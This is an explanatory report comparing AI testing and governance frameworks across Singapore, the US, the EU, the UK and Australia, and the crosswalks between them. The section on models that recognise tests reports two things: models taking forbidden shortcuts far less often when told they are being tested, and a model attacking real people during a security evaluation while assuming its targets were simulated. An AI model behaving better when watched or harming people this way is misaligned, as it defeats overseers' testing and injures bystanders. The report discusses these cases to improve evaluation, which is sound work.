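Process checks have a different weakness. A company can document that its booking agent may only view and reserve places, but the document won't stop the agent if the booking system accepts other commands. Having a manager approve each booking wouldn't help much either if the manager sees only the final confirmation.

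Logs that record each command can provide both kinds of evidence, because they are documents a reviewer can read later and records of what the system did. Entries created automatically by the booking system are more reliable than an agent's own summary, which might leave out the removed customer. The applications in the 2025 pilot were simpler, but testers of four of the 17 still had difficulty because they lacked detailed records of the applications' internal steps.

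### Singapore's starter kit for agents

IMDA's October 2026 kit for agents is called the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps, which a gym-booking company might follow like this:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists what the agent could do wrong, such as cancelling other people's places or reading their contact details.
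2. **Design tests.** It sets up a copy of the booking system with invented customers and asks the agent to book a class that is already full.
3. **Analyse the results and logs.** It checks whether the agent joined the waitlist properly, and also whether it opened any other customer's record.
4. **Monitor and retest.** After release, it watches for unexpected commands and repeats the tests when the agent or booking system changes.

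In the second step, a full class is a better test than an empty one, because the agent then has a reason to look for another way in.

According to Chee, the kit covers whether safeguards work, as well as the agent's path and permissions. Permissions and safeguards need separate tests. If an agent never tries to remove another customer in 200 runs, that is good evidence that it usually respects its permissions, but it doesn't show whether the booking system would have blocked an attempt. To find out, a tester has to send the forbidden command directly from the agent's account.

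The kit's process-side counterpart is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly, with humans ultimately accountable, and notes that case studies were added in May.

More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Singtel, contributed to the new kit, which contains its own case studies. But agreeing on how to test agents does not establish which results are acceptable. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo argued that testers must examine the steps between an agent's instructions and its output, and that users will eventually need standards for what is good enough. She said these were "still very early days".

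### Models that recognise tests

Testing before release also assumes that the system will behave the same way when nobody is testing it. Some recent language models make this doubtful. In Anthropic's internal audits, 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored highly for "evaluation awareness", meaning that signals inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

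A small experiment provides some evidence on both points. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. This line reduced the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently than if it works this out itself.

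If the effect is real, it could make test results badly misleading. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 7% of the runs it judges to be tests and 34% of other runs. If it recognises 80% of test runs as tests, testers will measure a rate of about 12% (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%). If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the rate in deployment will be about 31% (0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34%).

It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently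 attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected it was in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have recognised the test. Monitoring the model during real tasks could compensate for this, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

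Simple classifiers raise little concern about behaving better during a test. A logistic regression can't, because it multiplies an applicant's details by the same coefficients whether a tester or a loan officer enters them. However, the test data may not resemble the lender's future applicants. A company that uses a language model has both problems. It can reduce the risk that the model behaves better during tests by building them from real requests, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

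### Monitoring after release

Monitoring needs both process checks and technical tests. A written procedure sets out what staff will measure, which results require action and who must act, so that someone is responsible for responding to each alert. The measurements show when action is needed. Without them, retesting would depend on someone happening to notice a problem.

Companies can reuse some of their original tests. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Leigh Bates of PwC suggests using the language model that judged an application before launch to produce regular scores and alerts afterwards. But if the vendor updates that model, the scores may fall although the application is as good as before, or stay high while the application gets worse. A company can detect such a change by keeping, say, 100 old replies with human labels and checking each month whether the model still gives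 them the same marks.

The Foundation also suggests looking at how often people ignore or overrule an application. This is easy to record but can be ambiguous. If clinicians changed 5% of recommendations in the first month and 1% a year later, the application may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking. The hospital could find out by giving them invented cases with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch.

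### An alert threshold for a loan model

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. Lenders may take years to learn who repays, so they often can't measure a loss of accuracy directly and need to monitor something they can observe immediately.

The loan model is correct for 95% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones, so the share of self-employed applicants is a good measure to monitor. If that share is *s*, the model's expected accuracy is 95% − 20*s* percentage points. At launch *s* is 15%, so the expected accuracy is 92%. A lender that won't accept less than 90% has to act before *s* exceeds 25%. It might set the alert at 20%, where the expected accuracy is still 91%.

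The lender should also check how often this alert would go off by chance. The alert goes off at 80 applications from self-employed people in a month, while the lender expects 60 out of 400, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 7.

| True share of self-employed applicants | Expected accuracy | Chance of an alert in one month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 92% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 91% | 52% |
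| 25% | 90% | 99% |

False alarms would occur about once every 20 years, while a rise to 25% would almost certainly trigger an alert within a month. A smaller lender with 40 applications a month couldn't use the same threshold, because it would get a false alarm in about a quarter of months and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts. It could count applications over a longer period instead.

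The alert means that the applicants have changed, not that the model has failed. The lender's procedure might continue as follows:

1. An analyst checks that the increase is real and not the result of a new question on the application form.
2. Loan officers review self-employed applicants by hand in the meantime.
3. The analyst repeats the accuracy test separately for recent salaried and self-employed borrowers, using early missed payments as a provisional outcome.
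4. The risk manager decides whether to keep, retrain or restrict the model, and records the reasons.

This alert detects only changes in the share of self-employed applicants. If a recession reduced the model's accuracy on salaried applicants from 95% to 85%, overall accuracy would fall to 83.5%, but that share might not change. The lender therefore also needs to repeat the accuracy test on a fixed schedule.

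## The same three criteria in American, European, British and Australian frameworks

A lender that uses AI Verify chooses its own metrics and thresholds and faces no penalty for a bad result. The American, European, British and Australian frameworks also cover fairness, explainability and robustness, and none sets a minimum score for all systems. They differ mainly in whether an organisation must set its own threshold before testing, what evidence it must keep, and what happens if the system falls short.

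### NIST's Measure function

The AI Risk Management Framework deals with evidence mostly under its Measure function. In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the category Measure 2 has 13 numbered items, and three of them match the criteria most closely:

- Fairness (Measure 2.11): the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.
- Explainability (Measure 2.9): it explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets the output in context.
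- Robustness (Measure 2.5): it demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far this holds outside the conditions of development.

Resistance to attacks comes under security, in Measure 2.7.

These items don't name a test, so for Measure 2.5 a lender could add noise to its data, try the model on applicants from a new region, or run field tests like those in NIST's ARIA pilot. Under Measure 2.1, the lender also records the test sets, metrics and tools it used, so a reader can at least tell what a result refers to. AI Verify's item 6.1.1 is narrower but easier to check, because every organisation that marks Yes should have compared its model's performance on original and altered inputs.

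Under Measure 1.1, the organisation documents the risks it can't measure or has decided not to measure. A Yes or No checklist tends to omit these. For example, a lender might record that it can't count how many applicants it wrongly refused.

NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead. NIST advises against continuing with a system whose risks are unacceptable, but the framework is voluntary, so a company that launches anyway faces no penalty from NIST.

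According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST released the companion profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024. The profile suggests actions under the same item numbers, but it doesn't set pass marks either. The actions under Measure 2.11 include comparing a system's performance across demographic groups, and using metrics such as equalised odds where a generative model contributes to a yes-or-no decision. AI Verify's 2025 edition has no such advice for an employer that screens CVs with a language model. The profile also suggests counterfactual prompts and attribution methods under Measure 2.9, and red teaming for attacks such as prompt injection under Measure 2.7.

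### A framework under revision and a standard in outline

NIST is revising version 1.0. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The most obvious target is Govern 3, which concerns the diversity of the people who manage AI risks. Measure 2.11 refers to fairness and bias, so it could stay almost unchanged, although the framework's explanation of fairness also mentions equity. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework when NIST updated it on 30 September 2026. An organisation that cites the framework should say which version it used.

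NIST's draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation is at an earlier stage. NIST published an outline in July 2025 and still listed it as a "draft outline" on 30 July 2026, by which time a companion draft on documentation had reached its first public version. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. After that, NIST will have no more influence over the text than an ordinary contributor.

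The outline uses "evaluation" as the broad term and treats testing as one repeatable method of it. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A chatbot could pass verification because it answers within two seconds, as the contract requires, but fail validation because customers can't understand the answers.

The standard will not prescribe particular methods, because NIST considers them too unsettled. NIST also accepts that testing and evaluation may never fully settle some heavily debated ethical questions. This limit is sensible because people will still disagree about which gaps in error rates are unfair, even if a standard defines how to calculate them.

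On 7 August 2026 NIST announced a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Both documents will probably disappoint companies that want NIST to set a passing score.

### From ALTAI to the AI Act

The European Union began with a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published in July 2020. Organisations could use it to assess themselves against seven requirements. Its questions included whether the organisation had procedures to avoid unfair bias, surveyed users about their understanding of the system's decisions, and had steps in place to monitor accuracy. An organisation could answer yes to the accuracy question without stating how accurate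 the system was. ALTAI was voluntary, with no thresholds and no consequences for poor answers.

The AI Act covers the same topics, but for high-risk systems it requires test results as well as procedures. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then supplies it or puts it into use under its own name.

**Fairness.** Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system. Representative data don't guarantee equal error rates, because one group's cases may be harder to predict. The Act deals with results for different groups in its documentation rules. Under Annex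 IV, the provider documents the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and under Article 13, its instructions give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate.

**Explainability.** Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, but doesn't prescribe an attribution method. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AI Verify has a similar item, 1.1.4, but a refused applicant can't enforce it.

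**Robustness.** Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. It should be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protected against attacks such as altered inputs and tampering with training data. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions.

"Appropriate" is vague, but Article 9(8) of the AI Act legally requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. IMDA only advises this, so a company could wait until after the test to choose the fairness metric that makes its system look best and still complete AI Verify's checklist.

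### Procedures and results in a conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. For most uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. For some systems, such as certain biometric ones, an outside organisation called a notified body has to do it.

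A provider that assesses itself has three tasks under Annex VI:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system includes written procedures for testing, data management, risk management and reporting serious incidents.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, including those of Articles 10, 13 and 15.
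3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation.

The first task is largely a set of process checks, including whether the provider has a procedure for reporting incidents. The second depends on technical tests, because Annex IV requires test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider needs both kinds of evidence, and neither can substitute for the other.

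ABC Company's sample results could go into such a file. But the company would have to explain why a model whose accuracy drops from 50% to 26% is appropriately robust, which it doesn't have to do under AI Verify.

A provider that finds its system doesn't conform must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and authorities can also order these steps. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

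### Late standards and later deadlines

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European Commission requests from European standards bodies. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. These standards could therefore define "appropriate" more precisely, but they are late.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed the high-risk duties. The start date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance "without finalized benchmarks".

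There is a good case for the delay, because a lender that guessed what Article 15 meant in 2026 might have had to redo its tests once the standards appeared. But refused applicants must wait another 16 months for the protections, and the standards are unlikely to name one acceptable error rate for both loans and exam marking.

The Omnibus also simplifies documentation duties for small and mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans, and will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers will have more freedom to fit a plan to their system, but outsiders may find it harder to compare plans.

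### The British framework

The United Kingdom's cross-government framework consists of 11 principles, 21 quality attributes and nine testing modules. The attributes include fairness and explainability. CDDO also lists robustness as an attribute, but the framework itself divides it among others, including reliability, adaptability and security. One of the modules covers robustness and adversarial testing.

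Teams choose modules according to the type of AI and the risk. A simple rule-based system might not need elaborate adversarial testing, but a system that could lead to legal determinations about individuals needs exhaustive testing, possibly including an external audit before release.

For fairness, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* recommends bias audits, tests for skewed data, and checks of outcomes against equality law. For explainability, it suggests tools such as SHAP, review by subject experts, and checks that users understand the result. Its explainability module also covers whether explanations are accurate, complete and useful, which AI Verify does not require.

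The robustness module covers behaviour under stress, uncertainty or attack. Under one of the 11 principles, a system should also fail safely. Teams can measure this before launch, for example by timing a complete shutdown from the moment someone gives the order. A tax office with a very accurate model might still find that nobody on weekend duty has permission to switch it off.

Each team sets its own targets at the planning stage, such as a maximum error rate. In the framework's examples, one system passes its fairness check with no significant disparity above 3%, and an annual audit of another finds differences within 2%. These figures show how to report a result, and departments can choose stricter or looser limits.

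Testing of a major system usually ends with a recommendation on whether to launch it. Technical, policy and legal staff review the fairness results, and somebody signs off any remaining disparity and gives reasons. A department can therefore launch a system that it knows treats groups differently, but there should be a record of who accepted this and why. The framework has no penalties, though laws such as the Equality Act 2010 still apply.

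### Australia's criteria 95 to 98

Australia's technical standard has numbered criteria for government agencies. Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, on testing for specified behaviour, lists six of them under the heading "Agencies must". The first four are the most relevant here:

- Criterion 95: people verify that the design and implementation of the tests are correct, consistent and complete.
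- Criterion 96: the agency tests the system's performance against predefined metrics, including tests for fairness and bias.
- Criterion 97: it tests whether people can oversee and control the system.
- Criterion 98: it tests explainability and transparency.

Criterion 95 is a check on the test itself. It could catch mistakes such as a fairness test that leaves out one region or a script that counts missing answers as correct. Criterion 96 also advises agencies that buy off-the-shelf systems to consider industry benchmarks and comparisons with competing products.

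Under criterion 98, agencies test whether the intended audience understands the system's output, using a diverse group representative of that audience. They also test whether each user gets the right information. A SHAP chart alone would be poor evidence for this criterion, because it describes the model and doesn't measure anyone's understanding.

The next part of the standard, Statement 28, covers safety, robustness and reliability. Criterion 99 in Statement 27 is also relevant to robustness because it includes measuring performance under various operating conditions.

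Statement 27 uses the word "must", but it sets no numerical thresholds and specifies no consequence for a system that fails. The agency chooses the metrics and decides what to do about the results.

### The frameworks compared

Official crosswalks pair some of these items with one another. The table below sets out the main differences.

| Framework | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Threshold | Assessor | Legal force |
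| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Verify | Items 7.1.1 to 7.11.1 | Items 2.1.1 and 2.2.1 | Items 6.1.1 to 6.7.2 | The organisation's choice | Usually the organisation itself | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measure 2.11 | Measure 2.9 | Measure 2.5, with attacks under 2.7 | The organisation's own risk tolerance | The organisation, with people who did not build the system | Voluntary; under revision |
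| ALTAI | Questions about avoiding bias | Questions about explaining decisions | Questions about accuracy and resilience | None | The organisation itself | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Article 10 | Articles 13 and 86 | Article 15 | The provider's choice, made before testing | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | Binding law; most duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
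| UK cross-government framework | Fairness attribute and module | Explainability attribute and module | Several attributes and one module | The team's targets, set at the planning stage | The team, with approval from senior staff | Guidance for public bodies |
| Australian technical standard | Criterion 96 | Criterion 98 | Statement 28 and criterion 99 | The agency's predefined metrics | The agency | Standard for government agencies, not legislation |

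### One benefits classifier under all of them

Suppose a public agency builds a classifier that predicts whether people who claim housing benefit are eligible. If it predicts that a claimant is ineligible, a caseworker receives a recommendation to refuse the claim. Before testing, the agency decides to require at least 90% accuracy and a gap of at most 3 percentage points between groups' error rates. It then tests the classifier on 2,000 past claims that experienced staff have rechecked, 1,200 of which are eligible.

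| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 92% |
| Eligible claimants wrongly marked ineligible | 9% of disabled claimants (27 of 300) and 5% of others (45 of 900) |
| Most influential inputs | Income, then the number of recent changes of address |
| Claimants who could explain a sample refusal letter | 28 of 40 |
| Accuracy after adding typical errors to recorded incomes | 87% |

Eligible disabled claimants receive wrong recommendations against them 4 percentage points more often than other eligible claimants, one point above the agency's limit. With 50,000 similar claims a year, about 7,500 would be eligible claims from disabled people, and the gap would mean 300 extra wrong recommendations against them. The 95% margin of error is 3.5 points, so the true gap could be from about half a point to 7.5 points. Under NIST's draft standard, the agency would report this uncertainty.

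The agency can mark Yes on AI Verify's item 7.1.1, because it chose a metric and measured the difference. It also satisfies Measure 2.11 once it documents the result, but it must still decide under Manage 1.1 whether to go ahead. Under the British framework and Australia's criterion 96, the test shows that the classifier misses the agency's own target. A British team would then have to reduce the gap or get someone to approve it with reasons. Statement 27 doesn't specify the next step.

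In the European Union, Annex III lists eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use. The agency is the provider because it built the system for its own use. It would have to take appropriate measures against the bias, and it could hardly declare that the system conforms without a convincing explanation for why the gap exceeds the agency's own threshold.

The EU also restricts the data used in the test. Disability status is health data, which Article 4a allows providers to process to detect bias only where strictly necessary. The agency would have to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, keep the health data secure and eventually delete them. It also couldn't give other parties access, which may make it hard to hire an outside tester. The Commission had proposed a looser rule, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and Council restored the strict necessity requirement.

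An explanation means different things in AI Verify and the Australian framework. For AI Verify's item 2.1.1, the ranking of inputs is enough. For Australia's criterion 98, the important evidence is the result from the 40 claimants who read the sample letter. That result, 70%, has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the agency should test more people, including some with limited English or a learning disability.

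A British team would look at both results. An expert in housing benefit would probably ask why changes of address matter so much. The changes might indicate fraud, or the classifier might be penalising people in insecure housing, whom the benefit is supposed to help. Under Measure 2.9, the agency could use either kind of evidence, provided it interprets the output in context.

The AI Act sets different explanation requirements for caseworkers and claimants. Article 13 requires that caseworkers be able to interpret the classifier's recommendation. Under Article 86, a refused claimant could ask what role the classifier played and what the main elements of the decision were, so it wouldn't be enough to reply that the computer recommended refusal.

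The agency can mark Yes on item 6.1.1 because it compared accuracy with and without errors in income. But the drop from 92% to 87% is hard to interpret. In an example from the British framework, people qualify if their income is below £20,000 and their savings are below £5,000. If this agency used the same rule, an error of £500 should not change the prediction for someone who earns £12,000. For someone who earns £19,800, the same error could push the recorded income over the limit, and the prediction should then change.

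The agency should therefore report claims near the limit separately. It should also use the boundary tests from the British example, such as an income of exactly £20,000, which is just too high to qualify. A classifier trained on past claims may get these cases wrong because it learns a gradual relationship between income and eligibility. Ordinary code can apply the limit exactly, so the agency would do better to use the classifier only for questions that need judgement, such as whether an address is the claimant's main home.

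That choice would also affect which frameworks apply. The British framework covers rule-based systems, but the AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

The agency would have more to do under the other frameworks. Under Measure 2.5, it would document where the classifier's results may not hold, for instance in rural areas if most of the 2,000 claims came from cities. Under criterion 99, it would measure performance in different operating conditions, such as with online claims and scanned paper forms. Under Article 15, it would have to justify 87% as appropriate for people who may lose their homes if the classifier is wrong.

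If the agency launched the classifier despite the disability gap, it would break no rule of AI Verify or NIST, though laws against discrimination might apply. In the EU, the consequences depend on the launch date. A classifier launched in January 2028 has to comply from the first day. One launched in March 2027 has until 2 August 2030, but a significant design change in 2028, for example, would end this grace period early. The 2030 date comes from Article 111, which covers systems already in use when the duties begin, although Cooley's table gives it for public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

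In the EU, outsiders also have a better chance of finding out about the gap. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation they need through the authority that supervises AI systems. They could read the 9% and 5% figures in the signed test report. An agency that used AI Verify could keep the same figures private.

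## What a mapping between two frameworks establishes

An agency that has tested its housing benefit classifier under one framework will want to reuse the results under another. To help with this, governments publish crosswalks, which are tables that pair one framework's items with another's. Most rows fall well short of showing that an organisation that has completed one item has also completed the other, though readers can easily take them that way.

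### Four relations between paired items

| Relation | When it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Same topic | Both items concern the same subject, such as bias |
| Same action | An organisation that carries out one item has also carried out the other |
| Same evidence | One document or test record would satisfy a reviewer of either item |
| Same standard of success | Any result that is good enough for one item is good enough for the other |

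One of the closest pairs in the official tables is about citations. Action MS-2.5-003 in NIST's 2024 generative AI profile for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output. AI Verify's item 6.7.2 uses almost the same words to describe a policy of doing this.

The two items share a topic, an action and evidence, but no standard of success. Suppose a company checks 200 citations from its legal research chatbot and finds that 60 don't exist. It has carried out the action in both frameworks and could file the same record for both, but neither framework limits the number of false citations. The company could launch its chatbot, a competitor could reject one with two false citations in 200, and both companies would have completed both items.

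A crosswalk could specify how the items it maps are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan) describes a NIST method for mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents, which includes labels such as "supports", "equivalent" and "contrary". The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, labels some rows "No relationship" in its mapping of NIST's generative AI profile. None of the three AI Verify crosswalks has a column for the type of relation, so readers have to compare the texts themselves.

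### Nineteen broad rows

The first crosswalk, from 2023, pairs AI Verify with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It has only 19 rows, one for each broad category in NIST's framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* reproduces the crosswalk with the text of the AI Verify items.

The row for Measure 2, on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics, contains 30 AI Verify entries from all 11 principles. Measure 2 has 13 items, so there are 390 possible pairs, and the table doesn't show which are meant to correspond. A lender looking for the counterpart of Measure 2.11, on fairness, would find six fairness entries alongside others on staff competence and benefits to the environment.

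All 30 entries come from AI Verify's process checklist, so the row doesn't map to any of the toolkit's technical tests. The only explainability entry is a preference for models that can explain their decisions, which a company can document without evaluating a system.

Some entries elsewhere in the table had no text. They belonged to a planned 12th principle, "Organizational Considerations", which the Future of Privacy Forum marks as "In development". The 2025 edition of AI Verify does not include this principle.

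### Three rows on generative AI

NIST (2025) published a much more detailed crosswalk in May 2025. It pairs individual actions in the generative AI profile with items in the 2025 edition of the *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The table below paraphrases one row for each of the three criteria.

| Criterion | NIST's action | AI Verify's item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | MS-2.11-002: measure performance across groups, including how the system allocates services, with field tests, red teaming and parity metrics where suitable | 7.2.1: run benchmarks and red teaming for harms to people or groups, and decide whether the scores are acceptable |
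| Explainability | MS-2.9-001: apply explanation techniques, such as counterfactual prompts, and document the results | 2.2.1: prefer models that are easier to explain, document the reasons for choosing any other kind, and apply explanation techniques over time |
| Robustness | MS-2.3-001: consider benchmark scores when choosing a model to build on | 6.1.1: use relevant benchmarks to compare the model with another or with itself over time, for example by altering the prompts |

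The fairness items share a topic, and both include red teaming. But a test for toxic output, which is enough for 7.2.1, would be little use for MS-2.11-002 because it doesn't compare how often a system recommends men and women.

The actions in the explainability items overlap more, but a bank's memo on why it chose a language model would be evidence only for item 2.2.1.

For robustness, one record might serve both items even though their purposes differ. A company that compares two models on typical customer questions before choosing one could file the scores under each framework. But those scores wouldn't show how the chosen model handles typing errors unless the company had also added such errors to the prompts. A company could also complete MS-2.3-001 by reading published benchmark scores instead of running its own test. NIST also pairs this action with item 4.1.1, on safety tests.

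None of the three rows has a shared standard of success. Under 7.2.1, someone decides whether the scores are acceptable, but two companies can judge the same scores differently.

### A threshold that disappears

The NIST action GV-1.3-002 is directly about standards of success. The organisation sets minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and reviews them when it decides whether to launch. The crosswalk pairs this with two AI Verify items:

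- Safety 4.3.1: the organisation assesses the risks of each use, states which outcomes are unacceptable, and plans how to halt development or deployment if the risk is too high. Reviewers see the documents before launch.
- Security 5.12.1: the organisation manages the risks of model updates, for example by treating a major update as a new version.

The pairing preserves the review before launch and the possibility of stopping, but not the minimum threshold. A company could write that its chatbot must never give dangerous medical advice, red team the chatbot and mark Yes on both items without deciding how many failures in 1,000 prompts would prevent a launch.

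Item 4.1.1 would have been a closer match because it includes deciding whether test scores are acceptable, although the company could decide after seeing the scores. GV-1.3-002 doesn't specify a minimum score either, so one company could choose 80% and another 99%.

### Counting the matches

The May 2025 crosswalk lists 212 NIST actions, each with at least one counterpart in AI Verify. Of these actions, 160 have one counterpart and 52 have two or more. GV-2.1-001, on communicating incidents, has four, and the table doesn't show whether an organisation would need to complete all four or just one.

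In the other direction, the crosswalk uses just over half of AI Verify's items.

| Principle | Items in AI Verify | Items in the crosswalk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 13 | 5 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 12 | 0 |
| Safety | 17 | 13 |
| Security | 14 | 13 |
| Robustness | 10 | 3 |
| Fairness | 11 | 5 |
| Data governance | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 16 | 9 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 1 |
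| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **112** | **58** |

Only 11 of the 212 rows include any of AI Verify's five technical tests. The tests of feature attributions (2.1.1) and parity metrics (7.1.1) don't appear at all, which is reasonable because they apply only to traditional AI. That reason explains only six of the 54 unmatched items, since the other 48 also apply to generative AI.

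An unmatched item may still have a counterpart that was overlooked or left out. Under MS-2.3-002, an organisation evaluates claims about a model's capabilities with validated methods. AI Verify's reproducibility item 3.12.1 covers checking a vendor's accuracy claim with the organisation's own test set. The two seem a natural match, but the crosswalk pairs MS-2.3-002 only with the safety tests in 4.1.1.

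Some AI Verify items appear in many rows. Item 9.10.1, on getting feedback from people outside the organisation, appears in 19, covering actions as different as prioritising feedback by risk and keeping tests of human skill separate from tests of the AI. A customer who sees a Yes on 9.10.1 can't tell which of the 19 actions the company has taken.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certified organisation

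An outside body can certify that an organisation's policies, roles and reviews for managing AI meet the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate applies to the organisation, within a stated scope, and doesn't measure how well its models perform. A certified lender that followed its procedures could replace its loan model with a less accurate one and keep its certificate, although good procedures might well catch the problem.

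The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* matches the standard's 38 controls with AI Verify in large groups. One row matches seven controls on the AI system life cycle, including verification and validation, with entries from nine principles, so readers can't tell which control corresponds to which entry.

The numbering can also mislead readers. The table seems to follow an earlier edition of AI Verify, because it includes a 12th principle and items 3.13 and 3.14, which the 2025 edition doesn't have. It pairs ISO's data controls with Robustness 6.1. In the 2023 checklist, 6.1 was about the quality of the data used to develop a system, which fits those controls. In the 2025 edition, 6.1 covers the test in which an organisation adds noise and measures accuracy again. Someone using the table with the current edition would wrongly conclude that ISO's data controls correspond to a technical test.

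### What crosswalks are good for

The main benefit of a mapping is less duplicated paperwork. AI Verify's item 9.5.4, on managing incidents, appears in 15 rows of the generative AI crosswalk. A company with a thorough incident procedure can compare that one document with 15 NIST actions and add whatever is missing instead of starting again.

Crosswalks also help people in different countries use the same words for the same things. AI Verify's 2025 edition follows NIST's wording closely in places, such as the items on citations and explanation techniques, so staff who know one framework should find the other familiar. But the similarity isn't independent evidence that these items are worthwhile, because AI Verify's text probably derives from NIST's.

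A loose match can still be useful if the company reads both items. The bank with a memo about its choice of model would discover that it had never documented any explanation results, and could then produce some. NIST says the crosswalk is meant to help organisations align their work with American and Singaporean recommendations, which is a much weaker claim than equivalence.

### What mutual recognition would need

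Governments have mutual recognition agreements for products such as telecoms equipment, under which authorities in one country accept test results from another without repeating the tests. The crosswalks don't create such an agreement for AI. NIST and IMDA don't approve individual systems under these frameworks, so neither has approvals for the other to recognise.

Authorities that wanted to accept each other's results would first have to make the tests comparable. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99% of ordinary prompts and 85% of adversarial ones, and its responses are independent of one another. Three competent testers could report very different scores:

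| Test | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% ordinary prompts and 20% adversarial | 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 85% | 96.2% |
| Half ordinary and half adversarial | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 85% | 92.0% |
| 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial, counting a prompt as safe only if three responses in a row are safe | 0.8 × 0.99³ + 0.2 × 0.85³ | 89.9% |

With a threshold of 95%, the chatbot would pass only the test where it scored 96.2%, although it behaves identically in all three. The testers would need common datasets and metrics to avoid this. They would also need to be competent, and accreditation is one way to check their competence.

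Indirect clues to gender on a CV, such as National Service in Singapore, differ between countries, so using the same CVs everywhere would miss some local forms of bias. For bias tests, countries might do better to agree on how to write the prompts and let local testers write them. Identical prompts make more sense for failures that depend less on the country, such as obeying instructions hidden in an uploaded file.

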